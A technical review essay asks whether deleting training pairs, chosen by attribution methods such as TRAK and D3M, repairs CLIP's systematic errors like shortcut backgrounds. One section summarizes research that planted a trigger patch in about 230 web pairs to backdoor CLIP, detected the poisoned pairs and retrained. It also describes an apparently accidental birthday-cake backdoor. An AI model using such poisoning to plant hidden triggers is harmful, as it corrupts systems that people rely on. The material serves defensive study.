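# Whether Removing Training Pairs Repairs CLIP's Errors

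## How CLIP learns, how it errs, and what would count as a repair

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of models that place pictures and sentences in a shared space, so that a photograph lies close to a sentence that describes it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the first of them at OpenAI on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. To cover as many subjects as they could, they searched for text containing one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. Using captions instead of hand-made labels saved a great deal of labour, but it also meant that the training data combined what things look like with other regularities of the web, such as the tendency of camels to stand on sand.

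CLIP models make systematic errors, some of which seem to come from regularities in their training pairs. One possible remedy is to find the pairs that caused an error, delete them and retrain the model. Data attribution, the study of how training examples affect a model's outputs, provides methods for scoring examples, and the scores suggest which ones to delete. To judge whether this remedy works, we need to know what a single pair does during training and what result would count as success.

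### What one pair does during training

A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and the model then rescales the vector to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and increases as the vectors' directions get closer.

Training proceeds in batches. From a batch of $N$ pairs the model computes the similarity of every image with every caption, which gives an $N \times N$ grid. The $N$ entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs and the other $N^2 - N$ to wrong pairings. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

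$$L=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\alpha$ is the logit scale, a positive number that multiplies the similarities before the model compares them. The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$ among all $N$ captions. The other is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$ among all $N$ images. The loss is called symmetric because it runs in both directions. Radford and colleagues let training adjust $\alpha$ but capped it at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

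Each pair $k$ acts as a positive in the two fractions for $i = k$, where its similarity $s_{kk}$ is in the numerator and the loss pulls its image and caption together. It also acts as a negative for every other pair in the batch. Its caption appears in the denominator for each of the other $N-1$ images, and its image in the denominator for each of the other $N-1$ captions, and the loss pushes these mismatched images and captions apart. With the batch of 32,768 pairs that Radford and colleagues used, each pair appears as a negative 65,534 times per batch.

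Most of those appearances hardly matter. The derivative of the loss shows that training pushes image $i$ away from a wrong caption $j$ in proportion to the probability the model currently gives to that match. A caption about llamas therefore pushes a photograph of a camel much harder than one about tax forms, which has almost no effect.

This complicates deletion because the same pair can strengthen an error in one role and weaken it in another. As a positive, a photograph of a horse in a meadow captioned "a horse in a field" teaches CLIP to associate grass with the word "horse", which makes it more likely to mistake a camel on grass for a horse. But when that pair is in a batch with a photograph of a camel on grass, its caption becomes a negative for the camel photograph, and training pushes "horse" away from the camel. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via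 Influence Function* (2024), which adapts an older scoring method to this loss, therefore estimates the two roles separately. The derivation can isolate the positive role because it has its own terms, but the method only approximates the negative role, which appears in sums with other pairs' data. This difficulty does not arise in an ordinary classifier, where each example has its own term in the loss.

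### From similarities to labels

Zero-shot classification means labelling images without training on that labelling task. The user writes a short description for each class, such as "a photo of a camel", and the text encoder turns each description into a vector. The image gets the label whose description vector is most similar to the image's own vector. The softmax used in training can also convert the similarities into probabilities, by multiplying each one by $\alpha$, exponentiating, and dividing by the sum over all classes. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

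Suppose a model compares a photograph of a camel on grass with two descriptions, and the similarity is 0.26 for "camel" and 0.28 for "horse". At a logit scale of 100, these become 26 and 28. The softmax gives "camel" a probability of $1/(1+e^{2})$, or about 12%, and "horse" the remaining 88%. The model looks confident, but the two similarities differ by only 0.02. If further training raised the camel similarity to 0.29 and left the horse similarity unchanged, "camel" would get 73% and the model would choose the correct label.

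A modest shift is enough to correct the label, which makes a repair easier to achieve but harder to confirm. Two training runs on identical data also differ slightly because they start from different random weights, and that difference could correct the label even if no pairs were deleted.

### Which errors could training data explain?

*From What to How* (2025) documents more than 220 failure cases in four groups: ambiguous class names ("crane" the bird or the machine), compound nouns ("Egyptian cat"), text inside the image, and spurious visual correlations. These correlations, often called shortcuts, involve cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but are not what makes it right, such as sand for "camel". Some of these failures can be reduced without retraining. Radford and colleagues had already found that the text encoder can't tell from a bare class name which kind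 of crane is meant, and in *From What to How* richer descriptions made the models more robust, especially against text in the image. So it makes sense to try rewording the class descriptions before attributing the errors to the training data.

Rewording the descriptions given to CLIP does not always help much. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), a CLIP model labelled 81.02% of ordinary fruit and vegetable photographs correctly, but only 51.25% of a test set with unusual colours. Its prediction for a yellow eggplant, for instance, shifted towards "lemon". Better descriptions raised the second figure only to 55.09%, and the training data are a natural place to look for the cause of the remaining gap.

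Backgrounds have drawn more attention than colour. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test set called CounterAnimal from wildlife photographs of 45 animal classes, with each class shown on a common background and on a less common but plausible one. One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of ice bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass, and 87.76% of vultures against the sky but 41.84% of those in trees. Every CLIP model they compared did 9 to 30 percentage points worse on the less common backgrounds.

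The largest of those drops occurred in the model whose errors Wang and colleagues used to choose the classes and backgrounds. They needed to choose this way to test CLIP's own weaknesses. But some of that model's drop must come from the selection, so a newly trained model may well do better on these photographs even if nobody has removed the shortcut.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue that lower accuracy on unusual backgrounds does not show that the background caused the mistakes. They divided each image into coherent regions, blocked the model from using one region at a time, and recorded how far the similarity fell. They then compared the resulting map of these drops with outlines of the animal and its surroundings. By this measure, the background drove 6.7% of the errors on CounterAnimal and 9.1% on ImageNet, while confusion between classes that look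 alike, such as chimpanzee and siamang, accounted for 60.4% and 46.6%.

Those percentages probably understate the background's role. The method assigns each error to the region that overlaps best with the map, but as the camel example shows, a background contribution of 0.02 can decide the label even when nearly all of the similarity comes from the animal. Experiments that change the image directly also suggest that the background matters. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 different backgrounds, accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with little change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for others. Part of that fall could be an artefact, since the editing itself may make pictures harder to recognise. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut objects out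 of their surroundings before classifying them, which raised accuracy on all the test sets they tried, including CounterAnimal.

Backgrounds affect predictions to varying degrees, so a wrong label on a grassy photograph isn't enough to show that the model used a shortcut. If a model calls a camel a llama because the two animals look alike, deleting desert photographs from the training data won't correct the error. To claim that they have repaired a shortcut, researchers first have to show that it causes the error, ideally by changing the cue in the test image while leaving the animal unchanged.

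### Breaking a right answer and repairing a wrong one

An attribution score estimates how one training pair affected a chosen output of the model. The output can be any computable quantity, such as the similarity for "camel" minus the similarity for "horse", which is −0.02 in the example above. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), who introduced the TRAK scoring method, judge scores by how well they predict the effect of deleting training pairs. The sum of the remaining pairs' scores should track the output of a model trained on those pairs alone. If 100 pairs each have a score of −0.0003 for the camel–horse difference, deleting all of them should raise the difference by 0.03, from −0.02 to 0.01, and correct the label.

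The choice of output can change how training pairs rank. The same pair can rank high when the output is how well an image matches its own caption, but very low when the output is how much better the image matches "horse" than "camel".

Researchers test such a prediction with counterfactual retraining, in which they delete the pairs, train again with the same recipe, and compare the two models to see what the deletion caused. The recipe can't stay exactly the same, though, because with a smaller dataset they must either train for fewer steps or repeat the remaining pairs more often. Either change can shift a similarity by 0.01 or 0.02.

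These experiments take two easily confused forms. In a breaking test, the experimenter deletes the pairs with the most helpful scores and checks whether a correct association fails. In a repair test, the experimenter deletes the pairs with the most harmful scores and checks whether an error goes away. Most of the published evidence on large image models comes from breaking tests. The CLIP experiment in *TRAK* deletes the most helpful pairs. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) studies systems that generate pictures from text. It retrains them without the images a scoring method selected and checks whether they get worse at producing a target picture. Success in a breaking test shows that the deleted examples mattered, but not that the same scores can find the examples behind a mistake.

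Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, ran both tests on text classifiers and found that scores can pass the breaking test but fail the repair test. Deleting the helpful examples should lower the model's output for the true class (the breaking test), and deleting the harmful ones should raise it (the repair test). For a small network that sorted news articles by topic, scores computed from the first layer passed both tests, with average changes of −0.077 and +0.045. Scores from the last layer, a common choice because it takes little computation, passed the breaking test with a change of −0.016 but failed the repair test, where deleting the supposedly harmful examples lowered the output by an average of 0.032.

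There is a more basic reason why breaking a correct association by removing pairs doesn't show that removal can repair an error. When a subject is rare, a correct association may rest on a few pairs, and the model can't learn it without them. An error may instead come from pairs the corpus lacks. If the corpus has hardly any images of camels on grass, deleting other pairs won't supply them. Deleting enough images of camels on sand could weaken the link between camels and sand, but it would also leave the model fewer images of camels to learn from.

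Deletion has the best chance of repairing an error that a handful of bad examples caused. Experiments on small image classifiers suggest that such errors are possible. *Datamodels* (2022) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and found that for half of the test images, consistently mislabelling 35 training images was enough to flip the prediction. But each set of 35 was deliberately chosen to do the most damage to one test image, so the result doesn't show whether the web contains similar sets by accident.

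Repair has been tested outside CLIP. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought influence scores into modern machine learning, includes an early test on a spam filter. The experimenters flipped a random 10% of the training labels, then simulated a person checking emails in order of influence and correcting any wrong label. This restored the dataset with fewer checks than a random order did. But the test corrected examples rather than removing them, and it relied on a checker who knew the right answers. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) tested removal. They deleted the training examples that most harmed worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup of test images where the model does worst, and trained again. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 75.6% on a task of judging age from faces, and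 from 57.9% to 87.2% on birds photographed against land or water. This is strong evidence that deletion can repair an ordinary classifier with a known bias and a fixed set of labels, but CLIP has neither a fixed label set nor a separate loss term for each example.

### The controls a repair claim needs

A strict definition of repair is a fall in the target error on unseen images that exceeds what random removal of as many pairs gives. Write $E(S)$ for the error rate after training on the full set $S$, $D$ for the deleted pairs and $R$ for a random set of the same size. A repair then requires both

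$$E(S \setminus D) < E(S) \quad\text{and}\quad E(S \setminus D) < E(S \setminus R)$$

where each error rate is an average over several training runs. If a model mislabels 40% of camels on grass, a random deletion leaves it at 39% and a targeted one at 33%, the repair is worth 6 points and not 7. Five controls stand behind a claim like that:

- The test images must be new. Scores depend on the particular photographs used to compute them, and a deletion list can fit the quirks of those photographs much as a model can overfit its training set. A repair should carry over to other camels on other grass.
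- Random removal of the same number of pairs shows what a smaller dataset and a fresh start do on their own. The comparison has to be like for like. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), which corrects errors by a few extra training steps on influential examples, draws its random baseline only from training points that carry the same label as the wrong prediction.
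- Removal of merely similar pairs is a harder comparison. It takes out the training images that look most like the failing one, with no attribution at all. *GUDA* (2026), a study of image generators, makes the point that similarity measures association and does not capture what removal would do. If deleting look-alikes works just as well, the expensive scores have added nothing.
- Several training seeds are necessary, a seed being the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Yeh and colleagues define their measures as averages over retraining runs for this reason. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), also on image generators, reports five seeds and removes the most and the least valuable contributors in separate experiments, so that breaking and repairing do not blur into one figure.
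- A check on other tasks catches repairs that cost more than they bring. Reading text in images is among the abilities that Radford and colleagues found CLIP to acquire in training, and deleting pairs whose captions repeat text in the image might cure the habit of reading labels and take away the ability to read along with it.

Counting how many predicted labels flip after training pairs are removed does not show whether CLIP has been repaired. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) offers algorithms that search for the smallest set of training points whose deletion would flip a given prediction. The size of that set is a useful measure of how fragile the prediction is, but a flip can also make a correct prediction wrong, and a removal that corrects the label of one photograph may introduce several new mistakes.

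### Three views of where an error comes from

One view is that each error is localized, meaning it comes from a small, identifiable set of training pairs, and that deleting that set repairs it. Another is that the error is diffuse, with its cause spread across a large share of the corpus, so no small deletion will change much. Others would stop tracing individual errors and choose the whole training set by a general rule. Researchers compare such rules on DataComp, a benchmark that fixes CLIP's training recipe and varies only the choice of pairs.

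## The view that a few pairs teach each error

A few pairs could plausibly cause each of CLIP's errors because most of the 400 million pairs it was trained on have little to do with any given mistake. Radford and colleagues limited each search query to 20,000 pairs, which is 0.005% of the total. Camels, for example, will have turned up under other queries too, but pairs that mention them are still likely to be a tiny share of the corpus. If CLIP has learned something wrong about camels, those pairs are the obvious place to look, and the ones that cause the error may be fewer still.

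The best evidence that so few pairs can matter comes from Park and colleagues, who tried their scoring method, TRAK, on a small CLIP model.

### How TRAK scores a pair

For CLIP, Park and colleagues chose an output that measures how well the model matches an image with its own caption. It combines the two probabilities in the training loss, $p_1$ for the right caption given image $i$ and $p_2$ for the right image given caption $i$, by adding their log-odds:

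$$f_i=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}+\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Written in terms of similarities, with the logit scale $\alpha$ included, this becomes

$$f_i=-\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{\alpha(s_{ij}-s_{ii})}-\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{\alpha(s_{ji}-s_{ii})}$$

The output rises when the pair's own similarity $s_{ii}$ increases relative to the similarities of the wrong matches. Log-odds work better than probabilities here because a probability hardly changes once it is close to 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-odds. Summing the scores of individual examples also predicts log-odds better than it predicts the loss, which matters because the method will be used to delete examples in groups.

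TRAK then computes the gradient of this output for every pair, which is a list of how much the output would change with a slight increase in each of the model's weights. If two pairs have similar gradients, training on one tends to raise the output for the other. With millions of weights, these lists are too long to store and compare, so TRAK multiplies each one by a random matrix to get a much shorter list, of 20,000 numbers in the CLIP experiment. The scores depend on the gradients only through their dot products, which this random projection roughly preserves.

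For a target $z$, the score of training pair $i$ under a single model is

$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $\phi(z)$ and $\phi_i$ are the projected gradients of the target and the training pair, $\Phi$ stacks the projected gradients of all the training pairs, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct match. The inverse in the middle discounts directions that many training pairs share, so a pair gets little credit for resembling the target in ways that half the dataset does. The factor $1-p_i$ shrinks the score of any pair the model already matches with confidence, since such a pair exerts little pull in training.

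This formula comes from logistic regression, where it approximates the effect of leaving out one example. It fits CLIP less well, partly because CLIP's loss for a pair is the sum of two logistic losses. The formula also uses only the gradient of a pair's own loss, so it leaves out the pair's role as a negative for other pairs.

Chance differences between training runs are another problem, because no training pair can explain them. TRAK deals with this by averaging over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data. Park and colleagues used 100 models for CLIP.

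An optional last step sets small scores to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a few training examples, which is close to the localized view. The assumption rests on *Datamodels*, which found sparse scores in image classifiers but used a regression that penalised non-zero values and so favoured sparse answers. A short list of high-scoring pairs is therefore weak evidence that an error is localized, and testing this directly requires deleting the pairs and retraining.

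### Deleting 400 pairs from MS COCO

Park and colleagues ran such a test on MS COCO, a set of everyday photographs with human-written captions. Their CLIP model encoded images with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. They randomly picked 100 image-caption pairs from the validation set. For each one, they deleted the training pairs with the highest scores, retrained the model from scratch ten times, and measured how much the similarity between the target image and its caption fell. Deleting 400 pairs, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity by 0.36 on average.

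Park and colleagues divided each cosine similarity by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of image-caption similarities in the dataset, so a fall of 0.36 means the raw similarity dropped by 36% of that gap. If the gap were 0.5, the raw drop would be 0.18, still much larger than the differences of 0.01 or 0.02 that can decide a zero-shot label.

Park and colleagues also deleted the 400 training pairs whose images and captions were most similar to each target in CLIP's own space. This lowered the similarity between the target's image and caption by only 0.11. A third set of deletions had no significant effect. It used TracIn, an older method that adds up dot products between loss gradients at several points during training. The researchers mention no random-removal baseline, but the TracIn result partly makes up for that. If losing any 400 pairs and retraining were enough to lower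 the similarity, the TracIn deletions should have lowered it too.

TRAK often picked pairs that a person would not have chosen. One target showed giraffes, and its caption called them "a couple of animals". Its nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, while the highest-scoring pairs had the same phrase in their captions and did not always show giraffes. Another target's nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative score, which means TRAK estimated that it weakened the match.

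Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in mT5-small, a language model they fine-tuned on short texts. Deleting the texts with the highest TRAK scores lowered its accuracy on a set of facts by 34%, compared with 12% when they deleted the texts that a benchmark lists as stating those facts. This may be because the model learns from sentence patterns, so that a text about Bulgarians helps it answer a question about Koreans. If CLIP's errors arise in similarly indirect ways, searching captions for an obvious cause could miss most of the pairs responsible. Attribution might find them, but a person would struggle to check the list before deleting anything.

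The CLIP experiment, in which every target was an image with its true caption, broke correct associations and repaired no errors. Park and colleagues showed some of the training pairs with the most negative scores, which should interfere with the correct match, but they did not retrain CLIP without them. For a repair test, TRAK could score training pairs by their effect on how much more strongly CLIP matches an image to the right description than to the wrong one.

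It is also unclear how the number 400 would grow with the dataset. If 400 pairs were also enough in a corpus of 400 million, CLIP's associations would be extraordinarily localized. If it took the same share as in MS COCO, 0.5%, then 2 million pairs would have to be deleted, which is more than many whole datasets contain. A single experiment on one small dataset cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

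### Repairing classifiers with D3M

Jain and colleagues repaired ordinary classifiers with D3M, a method that relies on TRAK scores. In their task of judging age from faces, the training set contained too many old men and young women, so the network could use sex as a shortcut for age, and it did badly on old women and young men.

D3M starts from a validation set in which someone has marked the group of each image. For each group $g$, it averages the TRAK scores of training example $i$ over the validation images in that group, which gives $\tau_i(g)$. It then combines these averages into a group alignment score:

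$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

where $\ell_g$ is the original model's average loss on group $g$. The exponentials give more weight to the groups on which the model does badly. Suppose there are two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.2. Their weights are then 0.27 and 0.73. A training example that scores +0.002 for the easy group and −0.004 for the hard one has a group alignment score of about −0.0024, so it does more harm than good. D3M deletes every example with a negative score and trains again.

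Jain and colleagues tested this on three image tasks and a text task. CelebA-Age is the task just described. In CelebA-Blond, the task is to tell whether a person is blond, and 94% of the images labelled blond show women. In Waterbirds, it is to tell whether a bird is a land bird or a water bird, and the background usually indicates which. In MultiNLI, it is to tell how two sentences are related, and negation words such as "not" are a misleading cue. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average accuracy over all groups.

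| Task | Worst-group accuracy before | After D3M | Balanced accuracy before | After D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 77.96% | 81.05% |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9% | 90.0% | 82.59% | 91.08% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 83.40% | 91.46% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 76.0% | 80.92% | 81.54% |

The MultiNLI result is 76.0% in the main comparison but 75.46% in the appendix, a difference too small to matter. Balanced accuracy rose on every task, so the worst group's gains were not offset by equal losses in other groups. Jain and colleagues also found that D3M did better on CelebA-Age than random removal of the same number of examples. These are repairs in the strict sense, and the gains on CelebA-Blond and Waterbirds are very large.

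D3M's results support the localized view less than they seem to, because D3M removed more than a few examples. On CelebA-Age it removed about 10,000 of 50,000. That is few compared with the 30,000 it would take to make the groups equal in size, which is the comparison Jain and colleagues have in mind, but it is still a fifth of the training set. A fifth of CLIP's original corpus would be 80 million pairs.

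What the harmful examples had in common supports the view better. Jain and colleagues used CelebA's tags for features such as hair colour and eyebrows to divide the training images into subgroups. Some subgroups had especially negative scores, including young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows. Many images in the worst subgroups had labelling errors, such as confusion between platinum blond and grey hair. Deleting the five worst subgroups entirely raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%, more than half of the gain from D3M. So part of the harm came from sets of images that a person could describe in a few words. If CLIP's errors had similar causes, a search through captions might find many of the responsible pairs without scoring each one.

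When nobody has marked the groups, a variant of D3M called Auto-D3M can look for validation images whose scores depend on different training examples from the rest, and treat them as a group. Jain and colleagues applied both versions to ImageNet and found that a classifier relied on colours and accompanying objects. It recognised tench, a kind of fish, more easily when a person was in the picture. For red wolves, accuracy on the harder group rose from 22.62% to 52.38% with groups marked by hand and to 39.29% with Auto-D3M. Hand-marked groups brought gains of about 9 to 16 points for tench, cauliflower and strawberry, and overall ImageNet accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points. The exact gains are uncertain because each class has only 50 test images to divide into groups. Still, nobody had built these shortcuts into the dataset, so they resemble CLIP's errors more closely than the one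 in Waterbirds does.

### From class labels to captions

A researcher could in principle use D3M to compute a group alignment score for every pair in CLIP's training set, even though CLIP has no class labels. D3M needs labels for the validation images, and someone could easily mark a few hundred photographs of camels as standing on sand or on grass. CounterAnimal already sorts animals by background in much the same way. Zero-shot classification gives a probability for "camel" on each photograph, and the log-odds of that probability can serve as the output. In the training data, captions take the place of labels, and TRAK has a formula for this case.

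A bigger difficulty is that deleting a pair affects CLIP in more ways than deleting an example affects a classifier. Deleting a photograph of an old man from CelebA-Age removes one example of "old". But CLIP learns about camels, treks, Morocco and deserts from a web pair captioned "camel trek in the Moroccan desert". It also uses the pair as a negative for other pairs, which TRAK leaves out. This omission may be harmless for a deletion of 400 pairs from MS COCO, but it could matter a good deal for a deletion of millions.

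CLIP also differs from the Waterbirds network in its starting point. Jain and colleagues began with a network already trained on ImageNet, so it could recognise the features of birds before it was trained on any biased data. CLIP usually starts from random weights and learns what a camel looks like from the same pairs that link camels to sand. The starting point can't be the full explanation, because D3M also repaired CelebA networks that started from random weights. But telling blond hair from other hair is much easier than learning to recognise thousands of kinds of object.

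CLIP may also have less to repair. In *From What to How*, zero-shot CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors. Each D3M task had one strong shortcut and a small set of labels, which probably left more room for improvement than most of CLIP's shortcuts would.

The amount of data is also an obstacle. Storing 20,000 numbers for each of 400 million pairs, at four bytes per number, would take 32 terabytes for a single model, and Park and colleagues averaged over 100 models. Running D3M on a corpus of that size would mean scoring only a sample of it or accepting much cruder scores.

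Jain and colleagues did not test CLIP, so their results apply to it only by inference. The results make it reasonable to expect that deleting training pairs could repair a strong shortcut in CLIP if the groups were known, but they give much less reason to expect that deleting a few hundred pairs would be enough.

### Planted errors and an accidental one

Deleting pairs and retraining has repaired CLIP in one setting, where the researchers had planted the errors themselves. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used the 2.3 million image-caption pairs they could still download from CC3M, a web collection. They put a small black-and-white patch, called a trigger, on some of the images and gave those images captions about bananas. The link that a model learns from the trigger is called a backdoor. With the patch in 0.01%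 of the pairs, or about 230, the trained model labelled every ImageNet photograph that carried the patch as a banana.

To find the planted pairs, Huang and colleagues did not trace the error back to its source. They looked for images that lay in unusually empty parts of CLIP's space. One of their measures takes an image $q$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours in a random batch, and compares distances:

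$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $d_k(q)$ is the distance from $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $NN_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. A value well above 1 means $q$ is more isolated than the images around it. The planted images stood out because a batch of about a thousand pairs rarely contained more than one, so a planted image's neighbours were all ordinary images and lay far away.

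Huang and colleagues then deleted the 10% of pairs that scored as most isolated on DAO, a refined version of this measure, and retrained from scratch. The patch worked on 0.0% of the test images, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. For this trigger, deleting 1% of the pairs was enough. Random deletion of 10% would have left about 207 of the 230 planted pairs in place, so the smaller dataset can hardly explain the result. Two of the other attacks still partly worked after the same 10% deletion. A trigger made with a photo filter succeeded on 9.6% of images, and a combination of three triggers with different targets succeeded on 15.0%.

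One version of the attack closely resembles a natural shortcut. Huang and colleagues put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas, so every caption stayed true and the patch became a cue for the right answer, as sand is for camels. About 1,600 such pairs, or 0.07% of the data, made the patch work on 95.0% of test images. Deleting the most isolated 10% and retraining reduced this to 0.0%. This is good evidence that CLIP can learn a shortcut from a small set of pairs and lose it when retrained without them.

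But this detection method depends on the harmful pairs standing apart from the images around them, and that difference is harder to detect when there are many harmful pairs. When Huang and colleagues put the patch on 10% of the pairs, the chance that DAO ranked a planted image above a clean one fell from 99.86% to 64.88%. Comparing each image with 256 neighbours instead of 16 raised it to 99.98%, and the larger number also works when planted pairs are rare. However, photographs of camels on sand are ordinary and have plenty of similar images around them, so a search for outliers would probably miss them. An attribution score does not have this weakness, because it starts from the error.

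Huang and colleagues also applied their detector to CC3M with nothing planted in it. Some of the most isolated images were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. A set of very similar images also turned up, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". This caption appeared 798 times, which is about 0.03% of the dataset and three times the share that was enough for the planted patch.

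They suspected that these pairs had accidentally created a backdoor. To check, they searched for a pattern that would pull any photograph towards the cake caption when pasted into it, starting from one of the cake images. The pattern they found worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images in their own CC3M model. They also searched on a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and releases CLIP models, and found a pattern that worked on 98.92%.

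This is the most promising case of a localized error in real web data, but there are reasons for doubt. A pattern that starts as a picture of a birthday cake may make CLIP classify an image as a birthday cake because the pattern still looks like one. Huang and colleagues tried to rule out that their search would find a trigger for anything by repeating it twice with "great white shark" as the target. Those patterns worked on only 45.37% and 13.09% of images, but the shark searches started from random values rather than a picture of a shark, so the comparison favours the cake. The OpenCLIP model was also trained on CC12M, while the count of 798 is for CC3M. And it isn't clear that the cake pairs cause any mistakes on photographs without the pattern pasted into them.

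Deleting the 798 pairs and retraining would settle much of this, but Huang and colleagues report no such experiment. It would not be expensive, because the pairs share a caption that a text search can find, and Huang and colleagues estimate that a training run on CC3M takes about 100 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. If the cake pattern stopped working after this deletion but not after deleting 798 random pairs, the case for an accidental backdoor would be much stronger.

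A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that traced a named zero-shot error to particular pairs in a web-scale corpus, deleted them and retrained CLIP. Two papers address related problems. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) further trains a finished model to weaken what it learned from mismatched pairs, which make up an estimated 3% or more of CC3M. It evaluates the result with general measures such as zero-shot accuracy. *From What to How* starts with specific errors but attributes them to components inside the model. It flags a component that contributes far more than expected when CLIP confidently assigns an image to the wrong class, and a person then inspects the images that activate that component.

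## The view that errors are spread over the corpus

The planted patch was easy to remove because it appeared in only about 230 pairs. CLIP's natural errors may not come from such a small set. People have posted many thousands of photos of camels in deserts with captions that mention the camel but not the sand. On the diffuse view, CLIP learns to link camels with sand from all of these pairs together.

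The argument has three premises:

1. CLIP absorbs how often things occur together. If sand usually accompanies the word "camel" in training, sand in an image will raise its similarity to "camel".
2. Web data repeat the same association in a great many pairs, most of them accurate and unremarkable.
3. Each of those pairs contributes only a little, and the ones left after a small deletion teach the same thing.

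If all three hold, deleting a few pairs leaves the association in place, even if an attribution method ranks the pairs perfectly.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, put the first premise in formal terms. Their example is an image with the caption "a photo of a landbird", which doesn't mention the land behind the bird. Let $v$ be the image's vector, $u$ the caption's vector and $u_s$ the vector of the unmentioned cue. The model has a spurious bias when

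$$p(v\mid u)\approx p(v\mid u,u_s)\quad\text{and}\quad p(u\mid v)\approx p(u\mid v,u_s)$$

Mentioning the land in the caption would hardly change how well it matches the image, because the model already scores the caption as if the land were mentioned. This can happen when nearly every training image with that caption shows land, so that $p(u_s\mid u)$ is close to 1. Ye and colleagues show that such a model tends to label a waterbird on land as a landbird. They assume this high probability rather than measuring it in a training set. Still, their derivation suggests why a small deletion would do little, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.948 leaves the probability close to 1.

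This account leaves out the negatives in CLIP's loss, such as a beach photograph in the same batch as a camel caption, which weaken the link between sand and "camel". What should matter, then, is how much more often sand appears with camels than without them. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, use a difference of this kind to measure the association bias of a dataset. For camels it would be

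$$\left|P(\text{sand}\mid\text{camel})-P(\text{sand}\mid\text{no camel})\right|$$

### The arithmetic of 10,000 camel pairs

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 camel pairs, of which 9,500 show sand and 500 show another background. The table shows the effect of deleting sand pairs.

| Sand pairs deleted | Camel pairs left | Share of them showing sand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 95% |
| 400 | 9,600 | 94.8% |
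| 5,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 7,500 | 2,500 | 80% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 9,474 | 526 | 5% |

Deleting 400 pairs, as many as Park and colleagues deleted from MS COCO, lowers the share of camel pairs that show sand by only 0.2 percentage points. An even split between camel pairs with and without sand takes 9,000 deletions, or 90% of all the camel pairs. The association would remain even then, because if 5% of the pairs without camels show sand, camels would still appear with sand ten times as often as everything else does. Lowering the share for camels to 5% takes 9,474 deletions and leaves 526 pairs from which to learn what a camel looks like.

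The number of counterexamples sets the limit. With $n$ camel pairs that don't show sand, a target share of $q$ leaves room for only

$$\frac{nq}{1-q}$$

pairs that do. If $n$ is zero, so is the result, and the only way to get rid of the sand is to delete every camel.

This arithmetic rests on a third premise, the most disputable one, that all sand pairs have equal influence. Perhaps 400 of the pairs, with dunes filling most of the frame, each strengthen the association as much as 20 ordinary ones. Deleting them would have the same effect as deleting 8,000 ordinary pairs. Counting pairs can't rule this out, so defending the diffuse view requires evidence that simple counts predict what CLIP learns.

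### Predicting gender bias from counts

The largest test of this kind concerns gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied a public collection of web pairs used to train several OpenCLIP models. They ran a person detector on the 376 million pairs they could still download and discarded people too small to judge. A classifier then labelled the perceived gender of the roughly 200 million people who remained. Two people who checked 648 of the images never disagreed with the classifier about male versus female, although they sometimes chose "mixed" or "unclear" where it had picked a gender.

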